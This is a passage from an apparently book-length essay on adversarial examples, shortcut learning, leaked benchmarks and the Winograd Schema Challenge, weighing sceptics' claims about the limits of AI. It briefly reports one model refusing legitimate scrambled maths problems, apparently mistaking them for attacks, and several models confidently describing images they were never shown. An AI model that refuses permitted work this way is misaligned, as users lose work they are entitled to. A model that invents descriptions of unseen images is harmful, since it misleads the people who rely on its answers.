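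Later measurements contradicted part of this account. A network built from max(0, z) units is exactly linear within small regions of the space of pictures, and its response bends at the borders between them. If the linear explanation were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the response bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The adding up of many small changes still explains how a tiny alteration can have a large effect, but it doesn't explain why trained networks respond so steeply in some directions, or why different networks share those directions.

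### Patterns that people cannot see

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that even excellent classifiers were not learning the true concepts behind the labels. They called what the classifiers had learned "a Potemkin village" that works on natural data but fails on other inputs. This is close to the sceptics' charge that networks understand nothing.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a rival account. Training rewards a network for using anything in the pictures that helps to predict the label. A cat's ears help, but so might a faint pattern spread over hundreds of pixels that no person would notice. To make this precise for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they defined a feature as any function g that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

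E[y · g(x)] > 0

where E is the average over pictures from the source. It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] > 0

Ears would probably pass both tests. A faint pattern may pass only the first, because an attacker can erase it or replace it with the pattern of another class. On this view, an adversarial example contains real evidence for the wrong answer, in a form people cannot see.

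Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a training set that looked mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they chose a new class at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A typical picture looked like a dog but was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on the unaltered test set.

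The new network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the network they were made for, it should have learned nothing and scored about 10%, the rate for guessing. In a harsher version, where all images of a class got the same wrong label (every dog might be labeled a cat, for example), the network still scored 43.7%. A network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to give wrong answers.

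They also did the reverse, rebuilding the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that resisted attacks fairly well, so the fragility comes partly from the data. Faint patterns are not the whole cause, however. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit them.

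These results weaken the charge that networks understand nothing, because the networks had found patterns that hold in photographs they had never seen. These patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that many of the fragile ones are entangled with features that people recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes an experiment in which people chose the machine's label for adversarial images at rates well above chance.

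But the experiments do not show that the patterns are features of cats and dogs themselves. A pattern left by the way people collected or processed the data would be a shortcut, and it would also have helped on the test set, as with the start-up's blood test.

### Defences and how to measure them

An attacker can easily fool a network by altering an image file. Altering a physical object is harder, because the change has to work from several distances and angles and in different light. Networks have still mistaken stop signs for speed limit signs because of marks that any driver would ignore. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) also lists filters for harmful content among the systems at risk, since someone can alter a banned picture so that the filter passes it while people still see what it shows.

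The main defence is adversarial training, which adds an attack to every step of learning. It looks for weights θ that make the average error small after the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The program attacks each batch of pictures using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked pictures. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error at 86% or more, because random noise rarely points in a direction that fools the network. The usual method on CIFAR-10 now uses ten attack steps per batch, so each training step takes about nine times as much computation.

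Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly whatever change an attacker makes within the budget. Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the pictures the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the network on more pictures. Researchers have badly overestimated some defences by testing them with weak attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Four of the defences listed there for CIFAR-10 have a robust accuracy below 2%, and two of those came from papers at leading conferences.

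Adversarial training does much better. The table gives RobustBench's figures for a network without any defence, and the best entry from each year that brought a new record, all with a budget of 8/255:

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
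| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Robustness has improved, but the gains have slowed, and CIFAR-10 is an easy dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best entry on RobustBench reaches only 42.7% robust accuracy. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (November 2026) describes a new training method that reached 70.5% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and beat the recent methods in its comparison.

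Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same design and finds a loss of between 4.8 and 7.8 percentage points. The account by Ilyas and colleagues predicts such a loss, because adversarial training stops a network from using fragile but informative patterns.

### Whether scale will fix it

The 2024 record came from a test of whether scaling up would overcome such limits, as the optimists in Cremer's study hoped. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) trained networks of many sizes on different numbers of artificial CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted curves to the results. Their best network learned from 300 million of these pictures and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

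The curves implied that robust accuracy would keep rising slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the problem needed better algorithms and network designs, not just more scale. Their forecast extends a curve across nine powers of ten, so it could easily be wrong, and it applies only to the methods of 2024.

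They also found that a perfect score was too high a target. When they showed people attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, the people often disagreed with the original label too. From this small study they estimated that people would score only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. In one case the attack had altered a horse so much that people no longer thought "horse" was right. This tends to happen when the attacked network is robust, because subtle changes no longer fool it and the attack has to make visible ones. A score of 74% is therefore about 16 points below the estimated human score.

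To study the effect of scale more broadly, Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures, against visible changes: coloured geometric masks, blur and other corruptions, and unusual artistic styles. These attacks were much weaker than AutoAttack in that they did not use the models' weights, but the changes could be any size. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer.

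The attacks' success rate was about 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data, and about 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in weights. On the fitted line for data, the success rate falls from roughly 36% with the smallest dataset to 23% with the largest, which is about 18,000 times bigger. Even that overstates the effect of data alone, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, Meta's DINOv2, learned from a carefully selected collection and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images. In a small comparison using geometric masks, six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while most of the models tested against them got much worse.

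So scale helps with disturbances that might occur by accident in a camera image, but it has helped much less against an opponent who can search for the worst case.

### What a network counts as a cat

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) suggests why the worst case is so hard to fix. It defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class, such as cats, as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, including images that nobody would ever photograph. To sample from this set, the researchers started with random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until the network's confidence passed 90%.

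Then they estimated how many dimensions the set has. A sheet of paper in a room has two: one can move along it in two independent directions. A CIFAR-10 picture is a point in a space with 3,072 directions. One of their estimates, the participation ratio, measures how much the samples vary in each independent direction, calls these variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and computes

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

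The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction. For an ordinary network it was about 3,060, while for real photographs of a single class it was about 10. A different estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. (The paper's headline contrast, 3,060 against 20, takes one number from each method.)

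The gap matters because a region that extends in more dimensions is, on average, closer to a random point. A fly at a random spot in a room is usually some way from a sheet of paper, but it can't be far from something that extends through almost the whole room. In a simplified mathematical model, Salvatore and colleagues found that the average squared distance from a random point to a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. If the network's "cat" region runs close to every point, then it runs close to any picture of a truck, and a small change to the picture is enough to make the network label it "cat".

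They compared 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its regions had and the farther they lay from random points. Yet even in the most robust networks, the regions had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. The neighbour-based estimate was about 150, compared with 24 for photographs. For most classes the samples still looked like noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer began to appear only where the dimension was lowest, in the most robust networks.

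This supports their view that robustness requires shrinking these regions, but it does not prove that high dimension is the cause. The sampling method partly links the two measurements. If a region lies close to every starting point, the program stops after barely changing the noise, so the samples remain as scattered as the noise and their measured dimension is high.

The result extends beyond small classifiers. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the exercise with CLIP, an OpenAI foundation model that learned to match pictures with captions and can sort pictures into classes described only in words. CLIP takes in 150,528 pixel values at its normal resolution, and its region for "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions. The region for a string of random letters had about as many. Language models also remain vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

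### Robust networks still don't see as people do

In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether networks that resist small changes also share human categories, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, one labelling a picture "lion", for instance, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

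The participants largely agreed with one another. The majority view of the others predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time, while the four classifiers each predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because each picture set two of them against each other and the human answer could match only one. But none of the four stood out, whereas a classifier with human-like categories would have scored 85% or more, according to the researchers' simulation.

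The pictures were chosen to expose these four, so Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers on them. Those classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. Adversarial training controls what a network does in a small neighbourhood around each natural picture, and most of the generated pictures lay outside those neighbourhoods.

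Networks can also fail to respond to large changes in an image. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 pictures until they looked like coloured noise, yet the network still gave the correct label with nearly 100% confidence. A separately trained network, used as a stand-in for a human viewer, recognised fewer than half of the most heavily altered pictures. A trial with human viewers supported this result but had only five participants. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success.

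### Fragile and capable

The sceptics' factual claims about this limit have held up well. Networks were vulnerable to adversarial examples when Bostrom's book appeared, and they still are after more than a decade of research aimed at fixing the problem. Anyone who predicted in 2015 that a fix would need new ideas has a good case.

The inference from this weakness to limited capability has held up less well. While robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slowly towards 74%, the best accuracy on unaltered pictures rose to nearly 100%, and models such as CLIP learned to handle classes for which they had no labelled examples. These abilities arrived before the weakness was fixed. It was a real limit and hard to remove, but it was a poor measure of how far AI was from doing more. Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, so the more fragile of two networks with the same design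 is usually better at classifying them.

Ordinary accuracy is the share of naturally occurring pictures that a network classifies correctly, while robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each picture. RobustBench's undefended network has an ordinary accuracy of 94.8% and a robust accuracy of zero. The zero is a strong reason not to rely on that network where somebody gains from fooling it, as with a content filter. But it is little evidence of what the network can do when nobody is trying to fool it, since even programs that play Go far better than any person have lost to odd play.

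Comparisons with people also need some care, because an attacker can compute how each pixel affects a network's answer and retry thousands of times on an exact copy, which nobody can do with a human brain. Pictures altered using attacks developed on robust networks have sometimes misled people as well, even when they had time to look. Reznik and colleagues note that people may also have individual blind spots that no experiment has been able to target.

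## Did networks learn the task or a clue to the answer?

An adversarial example requires someone to alter the picture, but a network can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it, because it learned in training to rely on the wrong features. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many of deep learning's failures were symptoms of this one problem, which they called shortcut learning.

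### Cows, camels and grass

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and that in its source of pictures 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Geirhos and colleagues divide the rules it might learn into four levels:

- Most possible rules fail even on the training pictures. An example is answering "cow" whenever a picture contains a white pixel.
- Some rules, such as memorising every picture, fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures from the same source.
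- Shortcuts also pass the test on new pictures from the same source, but fail when the pictures change in some systematic way. "Grass means cow, sand means camel" is a shortcut.
- The intended rule, which looks at the animal, passes that test and survives the change as well.

The background rule scores 95% on the usual test. If every animal on grass is moved to sand and every animal on sand to grass, the rule gets wrong the 95% of animals it used to get right, and its score falls to 5%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a score far below that is a sign that a classifier is consistently following a wrong rule rather than guessing.

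Training does little to correct a network's reliance on the background. The background is misleading in only 50 of 1,000 training pictures, and a large network may be able to memorise those. The usual measure of error also tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem with drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A simple network easily sorted new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned to sort them by position. Shape and position predicted the right answer equally well in the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them that only shape mattered.

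### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known evidence of shortcuts in vision came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were the standard design for images.) They used a program that transfers the surface of one object to the outline of another, and made 1,280 pictures with conflicting clues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The networks classified the same pictures. The score, called shape bias, ignores answers that named neither object:

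shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17% and 43%. ResNet-50's top prediction for the cat was "Indian elephant".

The researchers suspected that the training data caused the bias towards texture. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer gave away the class, and retrained ResNet-50 on these pictures. Its shape bias rose to 81%, and it became more accurate under almost every kind of image distortion they tried. They also tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches nine pixels square and could not relate distant patches to each other. The correct label was among its top five guesses 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10% of the time on the repainted ones. Texture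 in small patches was therefore enough for fairly high accuracy on ImageNet, so training on it did little to make a network learn outlines.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputed the finding. It pointed out that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, giving it an advantage, and that people had answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one clue at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a classifier kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed the texture away. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. The same network kept 62% after training with modern methods.

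Others have criticised the scoring. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background alone raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on stylised pictures did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias, 80%, as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. When they let ImageNet networks choose from all their labels, the average network named the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures, the texture in 21%, and neither in the rest.

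So 22% is a poor measure of how much ResNet-50 depended on texture. But the studies agree that the older networks relied on a narrower set of clues than people do, and that different training could widen that set without a new kind of network.

Later models relied more on shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the original conflict pictures to models that combine an image network with a language model. The models' shape bias on multiple-choice questions was mostly between 53% and 74%, and changing only the wording of the instruction moved one model from 49% to 72%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds, however, that image networks trained in the standard way still mainly follow texture on a small conflict dataset, and that guidance from language during training shifts them towards shape.

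### The X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital

The same problem can be dangerous in medicine. In their review of shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

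Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 40% of the patients at the first have pneumonia but only 1% at the second. A program that uses only the token gives every scan from the first hospital a high score and every scan from the second a low one. Given one random scan with pneumonia and one without, the program will rank the one with pneumonia higher about 80% of the time, counting ties as half, although it has no information about anyone's lungs. As with the start-up's blood test, held-back scans would not reveal the fault, and it would take scans from a third hospital to do so.

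### Answering without reading the question

Language researchers found their clearest cases in a task called natural language inference. The system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or could be either true or false. To build large datasets, researchers showed paid workers a sentence and asked them to write one new sentence of each type.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple program on only the second sentences (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). The task should be impossible without the first sentence, and always giving the most common answer scores about 34%. The program scored 67% on SNLI, the best-known dataset, and about 53% on its successor, MultiNLI.

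The workers' writing habits had left clues to the answers, known as dataset artifacts. Workers who needed a contradiction often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. When they needed a sentence that might or might not be true, they tended to add a purpose, and when it had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their worked example changed dogs in a field to "animals outdoors".

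Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions into easy ones, which the half-blind program got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy questions and 72.7% on its hard ones. The second score is far lower but still much better than guessing among three answers, so the systems had learned more than these particular clues. Deleting the easy questions would still have left clues in the data. Removing all the contradictions containing "no", for example, would make the word a clue that a sentence is *not* a contradiction.

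McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that do use both sentences. They suspected that systems trained on MultiNLI had adopted three rules of thumb, and wrote a test, HANS, with thousands of sentence pairs on which each rule gives the wrong answer:

| Suspected rule | First sentence | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anything made of the same words follows | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
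| Any unbroken run of the words follows | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete phrase or clause follows | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

They tested four systems, including Google's BERT, which was then among the best. All four were almost always right when the rule of thumb gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, much like that of the background rule after the swap. Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs of sentences that differed only in having the two people exchanged. For example, it concluded from "The judge called the lawyer" that the lawyer called the judge.

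In 2017 Jia and Liang added simple misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a text, and the top systems' scores fell drastically, according to Gururangan and colleagues. In 2019 Niven and Kao examined why BERT did well on a test of picking the reasoning that supports an argument. They found that BERT relied on cue words, and that the presence of "not" alone was enough to beat chance. When they balanced the data so that such words no longer favoured one answer, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

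### Does a shortcut show a lack of understanding?

These experiments gave sceptics good reason to say that the systems had not understood the sentences or seen the objects as people do. Some sceptics also concluded that networks were incapable of understanding, but that claim needs more support.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability vanished when the experimenters controlled for smell. The maze had never measured colour vision, but that is no reason to conclude that rats cannot learn. Similarly, students who memorise a chapter can outscore students who understand it on a multiple-choice exam. An essay exam discourages memorising and may lead the same students to study differently.

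The training data may also be partly to blame. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that supported the first rule in the table and only 261 that contradicted it. A system could handle 133 of those 261 with another simple rule about the word "not". Other research had found that BERT could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. BERT seems to have had the grammatical information it needed but to have learned from MultiNLI not to rely on it. When McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the failures became less severe.

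The training data explains only part of the failure. One of the four systems was given a diagram of each sentence's grammar, and it did better on some HANS questions than two of the others trained on the same examples. A person who read MultiNLI would also not conclude that word order is irrelevant, because people bring a great deal of knowledge to the task. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues saw no sign that larger datasets eliminated shortcuts, or that the general language training behind BERT and GPT-2 had solved the problem.

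Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology, advising researchers not to credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score. This rule weakens enthusiasts' claims that high scores proved networks could read or reason. It gives much less support to the dismissal of general AI risk, which requires that networks' reliance on shortcuts take decades to overcome. Researchers could weaken particular shortcuts within months by changing the training data, although new ones kept turning up. A test that a system can pass by using a shortcut also cannot show how much more the system could learn.

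### Tests that leak

Foundation models changed where shortcuts come from. A system trained on SNLI's own examples can pick up the habits of the people who wrote them. A foundation model can attempt a test without such training, so it doesn't pick up the writers' habits that way. But it learns from text collected across the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers, and in that case a high score may reflect memorization.

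Models that take images as input still have this problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about pictures without showing them the pictures. The models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy across six widely used tests, three of them medical. They often described the missing pictures in confident detail.

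Some of that accuracy is luck, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions, and some is legitimate knowledge, since a patient's history narrows the diagnosis. But the models also scored markedly higher when the researchers mentioned the name of the test, which suggests that their training data included its questions or similar ones. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small model that could not process images on the public questions of a large chest X-ray test. It outscored every leading model they compared it with on the held-back questions, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Gururangan and colleagues had found the same kind of flaw eight years earlier.

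### Changing the names and numbers

A simple way to check for memorised answers is to change the question slightly. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths word problems, a man has five pen pals, stops writing to two of them, and answers two five-page letters a week from each of the others. He takes six minutes a page, so he spends three hours a week writing. If he starts with seven pen pals, the method is the same but the answer is five hours, and a system that has only memorised "three" will get it wrong. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) explains that such changes are meant to separate reasoning from sensitivity to surface cues, without simply making the problems harder.

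GSM-Symbolic (2024) tested language models on systematically altered math word problems. Changing only the names and numbers lowered some models' accuracy by up to 15%, and adding a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered it by up to 65%. The paper concluded that language models match patterns and do not reason formally.

The first of these effects has since become small. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems. It solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the changed versions. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in five only the changed version. The changed problems had been public since 2024, so they may have leaked into the model's training data as well.

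*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) is less exposed to leaks because it turned 100 of these problems into 4,473 new tests by rewording them, adding spelling mistakes, changing the layout or surrounding them with irrelevant material. The stronger models among the four tested, all from 2025 or earlier, handled changes to wording, spelling and layout well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled the irrelevant material, but the weaker GPT-4o mini did not.

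All four models made mistakes when instructions contradicted the problem, and they usually calculated an answer instead of objecting when a problem rested on an impossible premise. Answering impossible problems looks like a shortcut in the original sense, because every question on an ordinary mathematics test has an answer, so always giving one doesn't lower the score. The models did usually object when a problem left out necessary information.

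In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used much harder problems, from a competition for strong American high-school students, and scrambled the text in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words or wrote the problem back and forth across a grid. Each time, they told the model how to decode the text. Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two smaller models with downloadable weights. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer. Its safety training may have led it to treat scrambled text as an attack.

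The small drops are more informative, because a model that could only recall familiar wording would have failed on scrambled text. The large drops are harder to interpret, since a model that cannot unscramble the letters will fail even if it can do the mathematics.

### Right answers by the wrong route

A model that correctly answers a new problem may not have used the skill the problem was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry where models guessed an answer and checked that it fitted, extended a pattern from a few cases, or searched through numbers when the problem called for a derivation. A panel of AI models, calibrated on the judgements of experts with doctorates, flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection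 of very hard expert questions.

The panel flagged as shortcuts between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1, the weakest model in the study) of the answers that counted as correct. Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had accepted. At those error rates, it would overcount shortcuts wherever the true share was below about 30%, so the lower figures could be too high.

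Ren and colleagues also define a shortcut more broadly than the example of cows and grass suggests. One model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the number's sixth root and tested nearby numbers until it found the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer correct, and the method would work just as well on other problems of this kind. Guessing a formula from memory is a better example of a rule that will fail on other problems.

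Newer versions of the models mostly took fewer shortcuts. On the same set of problems, the share flagged for shortcuts fell from 49.5% with GPT-5.1 to 37.0% with GPT-5.4. It fell from 50.3% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% with Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

Ren and colleagues also told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to admit when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share solved correctly and by an acceptable method fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Shortcuts had inflated the original score, but about five in six of the original correct answers had not depended on them.

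## Did solving Winograd schemas show common sense?

The workers who wrote SNLI's sentences unintentionally left clues to the answers. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test of understanding without such clues, and in 2010 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge. It is named after Terry Winograd, who published this example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same, so readers must be drawing on what they know about councils, permits and protests.

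### One word changed

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences of this kind. Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." With "big", the pronoun refers to the trophy, and with "small" it refers to the suitcase. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, set out what a good schema needs:

- The two sentences differ in only a word or two, and the change reverses the answer.
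- Each sentence mentions two parties, and the pronoun could grammatically refer to either.
- The meaning of single words does not settle the question. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is no good, because pills cannot be pregnant.
- Common associations between words do not settle it either. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can pick the racecar simply because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Levesque and colleagues wanted schemas to be "Google-proof".
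- People find both sentences easy, ideally so easy that they do not notice the ambiguity.

The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun ignores the word that changes, so it gives the same answer to both sentences. The correct answers differ, so the program is right about exactly one of them and has a 50% chance of being tested on that sentence. The same is true of every rule that ignores the changed word, whether it uses word order, grammar or the frequency of the two nouns. On a test of 50 questions, such a rule has about two chances in a billion of scoring 90% or more.

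### A replacement for Turing's test

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if a judge could not tell it from a person in a long typed conversation. Levesque and colleagues accepted his emphasis on behaviour but objected to using conversation as the test. The machine has to lie to answer questions like "How tall are you?", and it can dodge others with jokes and small talk. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, fooled some people by imitating a psychiatrist who mostly encourages the patient to keep talking. Two judges who read the same transcript may also disagree.

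Each schema has one right answer, so a computer can mark it, and a person needs about 25 minutes to answer 50. Levesque and colleagues thought that a program could do well only by using background knowledge, and they called it "wildly implausible" that the statistics of words could switch the answer from the councillors to the demonstrators. Their strongest claim was that anything that passed was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense". They preferred the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people.

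This made the schemas a natural benchmark for sceptics, and Etzioni tried one on Amazon's assistant Alexa. The test's designers expected a program to need knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, probably written in a formal language. They called the challenge "far beyond the current state of the art".

### From guessing to 90%

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the history. The main results were these:

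| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun problems at the only contest | Best entry 58% |
| 2018 | WNLI, schemas recast as true-or-false questions | BERT-based systems no better than always giving the commonest answer |
| May 2019 | 273 sentences from the original schemas | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | WNLI | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | The same 273 sentences | 90.1% |

People score between 92% and 97% on the original schemas in most studies.

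The 2016 contest offered $25,000 to a system that scored at least 90% and came within five points of human performance. Good schemas are hard to write, so the first round used ordinary pronoun problems, most of them from books and other existing texts. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz list six entries from four teams in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. The best got 35 of the 60 problems right, after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the input files. Random guessing between two answers would do at least that well about one time in eight. No team qualified for the second round, which would have used Winograd schemas.

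The poor scores of 2018 were partly an effect of the format, and they understated what the systems could do. In WNLI, a system had to decide whether "The demonstrators feared violence" followed from the sentence about the permit. In 2019 Kocijan and four co-authors reported that the problems were much easier for networks in their original form, as a choice between two nouns.

### What changed

Older programs tried to extract the facts from a sentence, look up relevant knowledge and reason to an answer. They struggled more with the first two steps than with the reasoning. One logic program solved 84% of the schemas when a person supplied the analysis of each sentence and the background knowledge, but fewer than half when it had to obtain these automatically.

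Language models avoided this obstacle because they learn from ordinary text, in a first stage called pretraining. Having learned to predict words, a model can assign a probability to any sentence. To answer a schema, a program can replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and compare

P(… because **the trophy** is too big) with P(… because **the suitcase** is too big)

and pick the more probable version. With no training on pronoun problems, one such system scored about 64% in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 71% in 2019.

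The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on examples of a particular task. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reports results that separate the effects of the two stages. BERT scored 72% on the 273 sentences after fine-tuning on pronoun problems written by 30 undergraduates. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT pretrained for longer and on more text, scored 83% after fine-tuning on the same problems. It reached 90.1% when Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned it on their own, far larger collection. Better pretraining therefore accounts for about 11 of the 18 points and the larger set of pronoun problems for the other seven, and neither gain required anyone to write down facts about trophies or suitcases.

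### A harder version

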